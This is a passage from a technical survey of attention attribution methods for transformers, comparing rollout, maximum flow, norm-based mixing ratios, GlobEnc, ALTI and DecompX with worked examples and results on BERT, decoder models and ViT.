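| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Maximum flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

At the final layer, rollout and maximum flow agree with blank-out much better than raw attention does, and with gradients by a smaller margin. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that maximum flow is more reliable than rollout. The final-layer gradient scores support this, but the blank-out scores for the same layer do not. Results varied a lot between sentences, averaging 0.71 ± 0.24 for rollout and 0.29 ± 0.39 for raw attention.

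However, raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds only its own token, already reaches 0.69 against blank-out and 0.53 against gradients. Rollout through all six layers improves on these scores by 0.02 and 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that the last layer's weights are a poor guide to the input, but not that rollout is much better than reading the first layer's weights.

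After one layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual term, which halves every weight in the CLS row and adds 0.5 to the weight of CLS itself. This moves CLS to the top of the ranking and leaves the other tokens in the same order, so the whole drop in correlation, from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, must come from the rank of CLS. A drop of that size is plausible for short sentences. With 15 tokens, moving one token from the bottom of a perfect ranking to the top lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.63. The route that uses only residual connections has a weight of 1/2 after one layer but 1/64 after six, so CLS can move back down the ranking, which probably explains some of rollout's improvement with depth.

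Abnar and Zuidema also looked at single sentences. One was "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a rare proper noun. The model correctly chose a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" made it choose a plural one. Both methods gave high scores to "article" and to the attractor "systems". Abnar and Zuidema did not report the effect of changing "systems", so it is unclear whether its high score was a mistake.

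### The same comparison on a sentiment classifier

The agreement almost disappeared in a second experiment. Abnar and Zuidema used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the SST-2 dataset to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. On 100 sentences, the final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for maximum flow. No reported layer had a correlation above 0.14. The standard deviation across sentences was about 0.2, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.02, so the order of the three methods is uncertain.

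Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found something similar with the same kind of model and dataset. They compared rollout with five other attribution methods using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of tokens two methods put in the same order. Rollout's average correlation with each of the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. But the five methods also agreed poorly with each other. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for masked copies of a sentence, had a correlation of 0.06 with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a neutral input. The two clear exceptions, at 0.50 and 0.45, were pairs in which one method is built on the other.

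A low correlation therefore doesn't show which of two methods is wrong. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. Their earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), allows rank correlation as an objective test only where the true ranking is known.

This objection applies fully to the DistilBERT result, where the reference was gradients. It is weaker for blank-out, which measures what the model does when a token changes. But the result of such a test depends on the replacement. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) replaced tokens in the prompts of four language models with random tokens of the same type. The effects of two replacements for the same token had an average rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71. Blank-out uses a single replacement, the unknown-word symbol, so another replacement could have given a different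 ranking.

### Attention weights as capacities

The maximum-flow method uses the same layer matrices as rollout but treats the weights as capacities. A weight of 0.4 means that at most 0.4 units can pass through a connection, whereas in rollout it means that a position takes 40% of its content from another position. The score of token j for output i is the largest amount that can pass between them through the whole network.

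Let $f^{(\ell)}_{km}$ be the amount that passes through layer ℓ from position k above it to position m below it. The amounts must satisfy two conditions:

$$0 \le f^{(\ell)}_{km} \le M^{(\ell)}_{km}, \qquad \sum_i f^{(\ell+1)}_{ik} = \sum_m f^{(\ell)}_{km}$$

The first condition is that the flow through each connection can't exceed its capacity. The second, conservation of flow, is that the flow into each position inside the network must equal the flow out of it. Flow starts only at output i and ends only at token j. An algorithm finds a flow with the largest total that satisfies these conditions.

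A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity connection allows, so its weight is the minimum of its capacities instead of their product. Adding these minima over all paths can overstate the total flow, because paths that share a connection can together exceed its capacity. Rollout doesn't have this problem, because multiplication divides the content at each step.

The rollout shares also satisfy both conditions. The rollout content from token j that passes through a connection is the connection's weight multiplied by two shares. Neither share exceeds 1, so the content cannot exceed the connection's capacity. A maximum-flow score is therefore never smaller than the corresponding rollout entry. In the earlier three-token, two-layer example, the maximum-flow scores for output 1 are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.45, and the rollout entries are 0.395, 0.36 and 0.245. Both methods rank the tokens in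 the same order.

### A network where the two methods disagree

The order can change when a token's content passes through several moderate weights. Take three layers and four positions, with CLS at position 1, and leave out the residual connection to keep the numbers simple. Only these connections matter for the CLS output:

| Layer | Position | Takes from the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (CLS) | 0.3 from position 1, 0.4 from position 2, 0.3 from position 4 |
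| 2 | 1 | 1.0 from position 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 from position 2, 0.5 from position 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 from position 4, 0.1 from position 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 from token 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | each 0.5 from token 2, 0.5 from token 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 from token 4, 0.1 from token 1 |

Token 2 has two paths to the output, one through position 2 after layer 1 and one through position 3. Each has a product of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the rollout entry is 0.2. Token 4 has one path, with a product of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243. Rollout therefore ranks token 4 above token 2.

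Under maximum flow, each of token 2's two paths could carry 0.4 on its own, but both use the connection from CLS to position 2 in layer 3, which has a capacity of 0.4. Token 2 therefore scores 0.4 rather than 0.8. Token 4's path can carry 0.3, so maximum flow ranks token 2 above token 4.

Rollout and maximum flow differ because every weight below 1 reduces a product, whereas a capacity of 0.5 does not restrict a flow of 0.4. Half of what position 2 holds after layer 2 comes from token 2, so rollout counts half of the 0.4 for token 2. Maximum flow counts all of it, which would require position 2 to pass on only token 2's content, and an attention layer can't do that once its weights are fixed. The maximum-flow score is therefore an upper limit on what could have passed. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this looseness may help because the weights only roughly approximate how the network moves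 information.

They give an example with BERT in which the methods disagree. In "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", BERT gave "her" a higher probability than "his", and only maximum flow matched that choice by scoring Mary higher than John. In a similar sentence about an author and Sara, both methods matched BERT's choice. Two sentences are too few to show that maximum flow is better in general.

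Maximum-flow scores also don't sum to 1, because the algorithm solves a separate problem for each token and can reuse the same capacity each time. In this network, the four tokens score 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0.3, a total of 1.6. To compute input diversity from these scores, one first has to divide them by their total.

### Minimum cuts and bottlenecks

A cut is a set of connections whose removal leaves no path between an output and a token. Its capacity is the sum of their capacities. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. For token 2 in the example, the smallest cut is the single connection from CLS to position 2 in layer 3.

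The minimum cut strictly defines a bottleneck without a threshold. Pass-through mass measures how much of the output each position carries. After layer 2, position 2 carries 0.4 of the CLS output and positions 1 and 4 carry 0.3 each, so position 2 hardly stands out, even though all of token 2's content reaches CLS through it. A minimum cut shows this, but only for one output and one token at a time, and it identifies connections rather than positions. It can identify positions if each one is split into an entrance and an exit, joined by a link with its own capacity. Several cuts may also have the same minimum capacity.

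Cuts also explain why maximum flow can fail to distinguish between tokens. Each row of a layer matrix sums to 1, so the connections leaving an output have a total capacity of 1. These connections form a cut for every token, so no score can exceed 1, and tokens that reach 1 are tied. This may contribute to Abnar and Zuidema's observation that maximum flow spreads its scores over a group of strongly attended tokens, whereas rollout picks out fewer. Jin and colleagues found an extreme case in a decoder with 1.7 billion parameters, where the maximum flow always equalled the capacity of a cut in the last layer, so the weights of all the other layers had no effect on the scores.

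### The cost of maximum flow

For a model with d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a bound on the computation for maximum flow that grows with $d^2n^4$, the square of the number of connections, $dn^2$. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies this bound by 16, while the computation for one row of rollout grows by a factor of 4. A 12-layer encoder with 500 tokens has 3 million connections, and the square of that is 9 trillion.

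In Jin and colleagues' tests, with prompts of at most 307 tokens, scoring every token of a prompt took about 73 seconds with maximum flow and 0.1 milliseconds with rollout. Faster algorithms would reduce the difference, but maximum flow would still require solving one problem per token. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to decoders and suggests skipping or merging layers and grouping neighbouring tokens when the computation takes too long. This saves time but changes the network, and possibly the ranking.

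### When maximum-flow scores are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proposed a theoretical reason to prefer maximum flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the payoff of a group among its players. Players join the group one at a time, and each receives the increase in payoff at the moment of joining. The Shapley value is the average of this increase over all n! possible orders:

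$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[v(P_R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R)\big]$$

Here $P_R$ is the set of players who come before i in the order R, and v(S) is the payoff of a group S. The shares add up to the total payoff. Players who always contribute the same amount receive the same share, and a player who never contributes receives nothing.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's result is that a token's Shapley value equals the flow through it, under three conditions. The players must all be positions in one layer, such as the input tokens. The payoff must be the total flow through the players in the group. The algorithm must compute the flow only once, for the complete network, instead of again for each group.

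Metzger and colleagues found a problem with the third condition. Suppose a position can take 0.5 from each of two tokens, but the output can take only 0.5 from that position. Either token alone can supply 0.5, and both together can supply no more. Recomputing the flow for each group gives both tokens a Shapley value of 0.25, because whichever joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. An algorithm that computes the flow once may send all 0.5 through one token and none through the other, although the two are interchangeable.

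Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that a maximum flow has a unique size but can be divided among the connections in more than one way. When they solved each problem again with the network's direction reversed, they always got a different division. To fix this, they add a barrier term, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in any connection approaches zero or the connection's capacity. The problem then has exactly one solution, which must treat interchangeable tokens equally.

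Abnar and Zuidema's original scores avoid this problem because each token's score is the size of a separate maximum flow. Metzger and colleagues show that these scores are also Shapley values if the payoff of a group is defined as the sum of its members' scores. They rightly call this result trivial, since a token then adds its own score whenever it joins, and the average over all orders is that same score.

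Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that rollout values cannot be Shapley values. Their argument assumes that when a token leaves the group, the remaining tokens receive the attention it had received. The argument no longer applies if the weights are held fixed, as they are in their result for maximum flow. If a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its entries in a row of R, those entries are Shapley values for the same trivial reason. Any list of numbers, even a random one, can be made into Shapley values this way. Being Shapley values would be informative about faithfulness if the payoff were the model's own prediction from a subset of the tokens, but computing those values exactly takes up to $2^n$ runs of the model.

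Masking tests are more useful for choosing between the methods. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the tokens the method scored highest have more effect on the prediction.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
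| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Maximum flow | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |

Maximum flow and raw attention each did better than rollout on four of the five datasets. The comparison isn't exact, because Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's version of maximum flow includes the barrier term, leaves out the residual connection and computes one flow for all outputs together. They got larger drops, between 0.40 and 0.50, when they multiplied each attention weight by its gradient before using it as a capacity. Of the 14 methods they compared, this one did best on every dataset except Yelp.

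## BERT: how much the residual connection carries

Rollout and the maximum-flow method usually give the residual connection half the weight in every layer. Researchers measured BERT and found that a position takes only about a fifth of its new vector from other tokens. An error in the attention share α matters a great deal in a deep model because it recurs at every layer.

### One network, three attention shares

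In the earlier three-token example, one can keep the attention matrices as they are and change only α:

| | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1's row of R | (0.18, 0.64, 0.18) | (0.395, 0.36, 0.245) | (0.711, 0.154, 0.135) |
| Input diversity of output 1 | 2.47 | 2.94 | 2.23 |
| Flow entropy | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Output concentration | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Without the residual connection, output 1 traces mainly to token 2. At α = 0.2, it traces mainly to its own token, token 1, with only 15% from token 2. The two tokens have equal shares at α ≈ 0.52, so at the standard value of 1/2, token 1's share is slightly larger.

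Input diversity and flow entropy are highest somewhere between α = 0 and α = 1, because rows are concentrated at both ends. At α = 1, all three outputs trace mostly to token 2, and at α = 0 each would trace only to its own token. A user who knows that α is too large therefore can't tell from that alone whether the reported diversity is too high or too low.

The difference grows with depth. A route that never passes through attention takes the residual connection in all L layers, so its share of the flow is $(1-\alpha)^L$. Over 12 layers, this is 0.02% at α = 1/2 and 6.9% at α = 0.2, about 280 times as much. If the attention share α differs between layers, the route's share is the product of the factors $1-\alpha_\ell$.

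The average route takes αL attention steps, so it also becomes shorter, falling from 6 steps at α = 1/2 to 2.4 at α = 0.2. The share of the weight on routes with at most three steps rises from 7% to 79%. Maps from these short routes best distinguished texts in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

### Where the one half comes from

Abnar and Zuidema derived the weight of one half from a simplified layer that leaves out the value and output projections, which can make a vector longer or shorter. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a residual vector of length 4, its share by length is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so equal weights for the two branches misstate what the layer did.

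Even without the projections, the shares would be equal only in a special case. Each row of A sums to 1, so AV consists of weighted averages, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71. Dividing I + A by 2 makes the rows sum to 1, but so would any other α.

### Measuring the balance with vector lengths

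Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis in 2020. Instead of the weight $A_{ij}$, they used the length (norm) of the vector that attention brings from position j to position i. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it in BERT.

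For each head h, let $f^h(x) = W_O^h(W_V^h x + b_V^h)$ be a position's vector after the value and output projections, where $b_V^h$ is a learned constant. The vector before normalisation is

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_j\sum_h A^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$$

Normalisation looks like an obstacle, since it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum. But once the model has run, that standard deviation is a known number. One can then normalise each part of the sum separately:

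$$g_i(u) = \frac{u - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(y_i)} \odot \gamma$$

Here γ is the learned scale, with one factor for each entry of the vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The normalised parts add up exactly to the real output, apart from a learned shift that belongs to no token. This allows a split into what comes from other positions and what the position keeps:

$$c_i = g_i\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_h A^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big), \qquad p_i = g_i\Big(x_i + \sum_h A^h_{ii} f^h(x_i)\Big)$$

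The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert p_i\rVert}$$

Kobayashi and colleagues computed this ratio for every position and layer on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens in length. They compared it with ratios that leave out some components. RoBERTa, in the last column, is another masked language model with nearly the same architecture as BERT.

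| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at 1/2 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths, attention and residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, attention, residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The mixing ratio is slightly lower than α because it excludes a position's attention to itself. In rollout's layer matrix, the weight on other positions is $\alpha(1-A_{ii})$, so fixing α at 0.5 gives a mixing ratio of 48.6% instead of 50%. Mixing ratios of 18.8% and 22.3% correspond to α of about 0.19 and 0.23. The α of 0.2 in the three-token example is therefore realistic for BERT-base.

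The ratio varied little between training runs. Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, it averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Model size made more difference. The ratio was 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 15% in the 24-layer BERT-large. Rollout's fixed half is therefore less wrong for small models, which may be part of the reason it did well on Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer verb-number model.

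The order of adding and measuring also matters. The mixing ratio adds the vectors from all other positions and then takes the length of the result. A matrix needs a separate entry for each token, so each vector is measured separately, and these lengths sum to a larger total when the vectors point in different directions. Suppose 25 tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.2, all perpendicular to one another, and the position keeps a vector of length 4. The 25 vectors add up to one of length 1, so the mixing ratio is 20%. Their separate lengths sum to 5, which would give the other tokens 56% of the row. Both figures describe the layer correctly, but a user who builds a matrix from lengths must decide which one the row should reproduce.

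Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much a position's own token contributes, and found 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last, in texts averaging 58 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, α = 0.2 would give 80% and 8.5%, and α = 1/2 would give 51% and 1.7%. The smaller α fits the last layer much better, but neither fits the first. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient measures sensitivity to a vector and ignores how large the vector is. The gradient shares also add up the length of each token's gradient separately, which inflates the combined share of the many other tokens. Still, the disagreement is large enough that one shouldn't treat 0.2 as a fixed property of BERT.

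### Differences between layers and tokens

In both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, early layers mix more than late ones, so using a single α for the whole network misses some regular variation. The rank correlation between depth and mixing ratio was −0.67 for BERT-base and −0.98 for RoBERTa-base.

Positions with a MASK token are an exception, with a mixing ratio of 19% to 30% in BERT-base's middle and late layers, compared with 15% to 20% on average. This makes sense, since BERT has to predict the missing word from context alone. For most other tokens, the training task rewards keeping the word that is already there.

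The CLS position, whose row matters most for a classifier, follows a different pattern. In BERT-base, it mixes most in the last layer or the one before, while in BERT-large and both RoBERTa models, its mixing ratio is highest in the first layer. Using the network's average α for the CLS row would therefore misjudge the layers where CLS collects most of its information.

In BERT-base and BERT-large, rare words also keep more of their own content than common words, which mix in more from other words. In the smaller BERT models, this relationship is absent or reversed.

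Kobayashi and colleagues looked for the reason why attention adds so little. They estimated how much the value and output projections change the length of a random vector. With $\sigma_k$ as the singular values of the combined projection and d as the vector length in entries, the factor is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}\,\Big/\sqrt{d}$$

The projections scaled vector length by an average factor of 0.88 across layers in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. But a factor of 0.88 alone would lower attention's share only from 50% to 47%. In RoBERTa-base, the projections lengthened vectors by a factor of 1.30, yet its mixing ratio was lower than BERT's, so the projections' average scale can't be the main cause of the low mixing ratios.

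A better candidate is that heads give large weights to tokens with short projected vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues found for frequent tokens in 2020. Cancellation probably contributes too, because vectors that point in many directions add up to a short sum. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) found that BERT's position vectors point in similar directions but the projected vectors are much more spread out, especially in the first layers.

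### Rollout with a measured share

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested directly whether a better α improves rollout. They took the head average, set its diagonal to zero and rescaled each row to sum to 1, which gives a matrix A′. Then they mixed in the residual connection with a separate ratio for each position:

$$M = \operatorname{diag}(r)\,A' + \operatorname{diag}(1-r)\,I$$

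Here diag(r) is the diagonal matrix of the positions' mixing ratios. They also built matrices from vector lengths. In the full GlobEnc method, the entry for positions i and j is the length of the vector that j contributes to i after attention, the residual connection and both of the layer's normalisations. GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network's direct contribution because the network is non-linear and its output can't be divided exactly among the tokens. GlobEnc multiplies the layers' matrices, as rollout does.

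The experiment used BERT-base classifiers for sentiment (SST-2), for whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and for hate speech (HateXplain). The table gives the average rank correlation between the CLS row and gradient × input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its vector and takes the length of the result.

| Matrix entries | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no residual | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
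| Weights, residual fixed at 1/2 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, residual fixed at 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Lengths, measured residual, first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

For raw attention weights, a residual share of 1/2 was no better than leaving the residual connection out, and on SST-2 it was worse. Replacing 1/2 with measured ratios raised the correlation by 0.32 to 0.43 for raw weights and by 0.18 to 0.25 for vector lengths. Correcting α therefore helps in either case, but standard rollout is also wrong to rely on raw attention weights.

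Including only the first normalisation ruined the scores. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few entries in the first normalisation's learned scale are unusually large or small, and that the second normalisation has opposite extremes in the same entries. They suspect that the two partly cancel each other, so including only one distorts the lengths. The 18.8% mixing ratio also includes only the first normalisation. The 22.3% ratio, which excludes normalisation, may better reflect what a whole layer does, though both ratios give nearly the same α.

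Multiplying across layers was also important. On SST-2, GlobEnc's scores had a correlation of 0.41 for the last layer alone and 0.77 after multiplication. The multiplied scores changed little after the first few layers, which suggests that those layers determine which tokens matter most in BERT.

### Direction as well as length

A long vector may contribute little to the sum. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) to one position. The second and third cancel, so the sum equals the first vector, (4, 0). Shares proportional to vector length would still be 40%, 30% and 30%.

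*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* addresses this with a method named ALTI. It starts from the same decomposition as Kobayashi and colleagues, with $T_{ij}$ as the vector that position j contributes to output $y_i$. Each entry then depends on how close that vector is to the output:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\big)}$$

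The subscript 1 means that distances and lengths are sums of absolute values, which keeps a few extreme entries from dominating as they would if squared. In the example, the first vector is at distance 0 from the output and gets a score of 4. The other two are at distance 7, which is more than the output's length of 4, so they get 0 and the first token gets all of the row's weight.

The residual connection enters through $T_{ii}$, so ALTI doesn't need an α. Every row sums to 1, and ALTI multiplies the matrices of all layers in the usual order. All metrics defined for R can therefore be computed from ALTI's product with the same formulas.

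However, a token can affect the output even when ALTI gives it a share of zero. Removing the second token in the example would change the sum from (4, 0) to (4, −3), although ALTI gives that token no share. This happens because ALTI measures how much a vector resembles the output rather than how much the output depends on it.

To test faithfulness, the ALTI study removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of BERT's prediction fell. It combined the drops at several removal levels, up to half the tokens, into one score, with higher scores indicating greater faithfulness. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method on average, adds up gradients along a path from an input of MASK tokens to the real input.

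| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |

ALTI did best on all four datasets and plain rollout did worst. The opposite test keeps only the top tokens and checks whether the prediction holds. It gave the same order, except that GlobEnc stayed behind integrated gradients on Yelp too. The verb-number column again uses Linzen and colleagues' data, but with a pre-trained BERT whose answer comes from the MASK position.

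GlobEnc's high correlations were measured against gradient × input, which scored only 0.199 on SST-2, well below ALTI's 0.317. A method that agreed perfectly with gradient × input would also score 0.199, so high agreement with gradients is a weak goal for an importance score.

A further comparison suggests that the gain comes mostly from using the vectors' directions. With ordinary squared lengths in place of absolute values, ALTI still scored 0.300 on SST-2, while entries based only on the lengths of the same vectors scored 0.134. Adding the second normalisation made almost no difference to ALTI, but it had a large effect on GlobEnc's correlations. Unfamiliar inputs bias the removal test for every method in the table.

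ALTI shares one limitation with rollout: it stops before the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every class.

### What multiplication still loses

ALTI and GlobEnc reduce vectors to single numbers at each layer before multiplying the layers' matrices. This assumes that a position passes on the tokens' contributions in the same proportions as it holds them, which need not be true. Suppose a position holds (3, 0) from token 1 and (0, 1) from token 2, so token 1 contributes 75% by vector length. If the next layer's projection keeps only the second entry, everything the position passes on comes from token 2, but the product of the matrices would still assign 75% to token 1.

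DecompX, which the GlobEnc researchers published with another colleague in 2023, avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input token at every position and carrying these vectors through the layers, instead of multiplying layer matrices. It replaces the feed-forward network's non-linear function with a linear approximation so that it can divide the result among the tokens. It also continues through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for a particular class. In the paper's faithfulness tests, DecompX did better than gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods. Keeping separate vectors takes more memory, since a 58-token sentence needs 3,364 vectors (58 at each position) instead of 58. Because there are no layer matrices, the simple formula for pass-through mass no longer applies.

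Brunner and colleagues' effective attention removes the part of an attention matrix that cannot affect the head's output. It doesn't correct for the residual connection, because the head still adds the same vector to the residual stream. Effective attention also doesn't fit directly into rollout, because its rows can sum to less than 1. This can happen, for instance, when a token's projected vector is zero, since effective attention gives that token a weight of zero. Abnar and Zuidema suggested using effective attention in their method as future work. Modarressi and colleagues point out that it leaves out the other components of the layer and requires a matrix decomposition that takes a lot of computation.

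### Measured shares in newer language models

The BERT measurements describe encoders from 2018 and 2019. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured α in ten decoder language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including BLOOM, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They used the Shapley value with two players, the residual vectors x and the attention output a. The payoff is the length of the sum. Attention either comes first and adds $\lVert a\rVert$, or comes second and adds $\lVert x+a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert$. The average of the two, divided by the total, is

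$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert a\rVert + \lVert x+a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+a\rVert}$$

This takes direction into account, unlike a simple ratio of lengths. For a residual vector of length 4 and an attention output of length 1, α is 0.2 if they point in the same direction, 0.14 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

They then checked which α best predicts how influence on the next token is spread across a text's positions, using average gradients as the reference. They measured the error as the average distance that weight would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Over ten models and three collections of text, with 256 tokens per text, the average error was 0.62 without the residual connection, 0.60 with a fixed half (about 153 positions) and 0.09 with measured shares (about 23 positions).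 Using blank-out instead of gradients as the reference gave nearly the same result, 0.63 against 0.10.

Measured shares had a smaller advantage over a fixed half in some settings. With 2,048 tokens, they reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.14 for BLOOM-7B1, compared with 0.74 to 0.06 for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The error also depended on how α was defined. On one collection of text, the simple ratio of lengths gave an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley formula. The simple ratio was better for three of the ten models but much worse for the largest Qwen model, at 0.48 against 0.12.

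Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the share by multiplying every attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicting how influence would shift towards or away from the first and last 26 positions. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts were usually smaller than predicted. In MPT-7B, weakening attention was predicted to raise the influence of the last 26 positions by 8.9 percentage points, but it raised it by only 1.6. One likely reason is that the predictions kept the attention patterns fixed, whereas later layers in the real model respond to the change.

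All of these tests concern profiles averaged over about 1,000 texts, and for five of the models the calculation used attention weights that depend only on position, not on the words. The results are strong evidence against fixing the residual connection's share at one half in deep decoders, but they don't show that rollout with measured shares would pick out the right word in a particular sentence.

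Some newer designs no longer use a plain residual addition. In the image model DINOv2, the balance depends on a learned factor for each entry of the vector, as *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* notes, so no single α describes it exactly. The Kimi Team introduced another design, Attention Residuals, in 2026. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer's input in this design as a weighted sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers, with softmax weights that the model computes as it runs.

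The layer matrix $(1-\alpha)I + \alpha A$ does not suit such a model, because a layer can draw directly on any earlier one. One would have to trace each layer's output back to the input separately, combine these traces using the softmax weights to get a trace for the next layer's input, and then apply that layer's attention matrix. The softmax weights are available from the run, but they multiply vectors of different lengths, so they would also need correcting before they could be used as shares.

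## Image classifiers: what averaging the heads loses

A measured attention share corrects the total weight given to attention, but rollout still averages all the heads in a layer. Rollout is a common way to make heatmaps for image classifiers such as ViT-base, a model by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To make a heatmap, a user takes the CLS row of R, drops the entry for CLS itself, arranges the 196 patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid to the image size. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) still averages all 12 heads. It also fine-tunes the model through the resulting map to bring the map closer to human attention, so errors from the averaging can affect the model too.

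### Every sequence of heads gets the same weight

Each layer's head average is a sum of H matrices divided by H. Multiplying the averages of L layers and expanding the product gives one term for every way of choosing a head in each layer:

$$A^{(L)}\cdots A^{(1)} = \frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} A^{(L,h_L)}\cdots A^{(1,h_1)}$$

For 12 layers of 12 heads there are 12¹² terms, about 9 trillion, all with the same weight. The residual connection adds routes that skip some layers. At α = 1/2, a route through k particular heads has weight $1/(2^{12}\cdot 12^k)$, which depends on how many heads the route uses but not on which ones.

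A network with two tokens shows what can go wrong. Each of its two layers has a keep head, in which every position attends only to itself, and a swap head, in which every position attends only to the other:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector at each position has four entries. Entry 1 holds the token's content, the other three start at zero, and the classifier reads only entry 4.

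| Head | Attention | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, keep | K | entry 1 to entry 2 |
| Layer 1, swap | S | entry 1 to entry 3 |
| Layer 2, keep | K | entry 2 to entry 4 |
| Layer 2, swap | S | entry 3 to entry 4 |

Each head in layer 2 reads only what its counterpart in layer 1 wrote. The two keep heads leave content in place, while the two swap heads move it to the other position and back. Each token's content therefore ends where it began, so the correct end-to-end matrix is the identity.

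The head average is 0.5 everywhere in both layers, and so is the product:

$$\tfrac14\,(KK + KS + SK + SS) = \tfrac12\,(I + S) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the weight goes to KS and SK, which carry nothing in this network. As a result, input diversity is 2 instead of 1 and flow entropy is 1 instead of 0, the largest error possible with two tokens. Output concentration is 0.5 for both matrices, so it does not reveal the mistake. Adding the residual connection at α = 1/2 changes output 1's row to (0.625, 0.375). With 12 such layers, the row is (0.5001, 0.4999).

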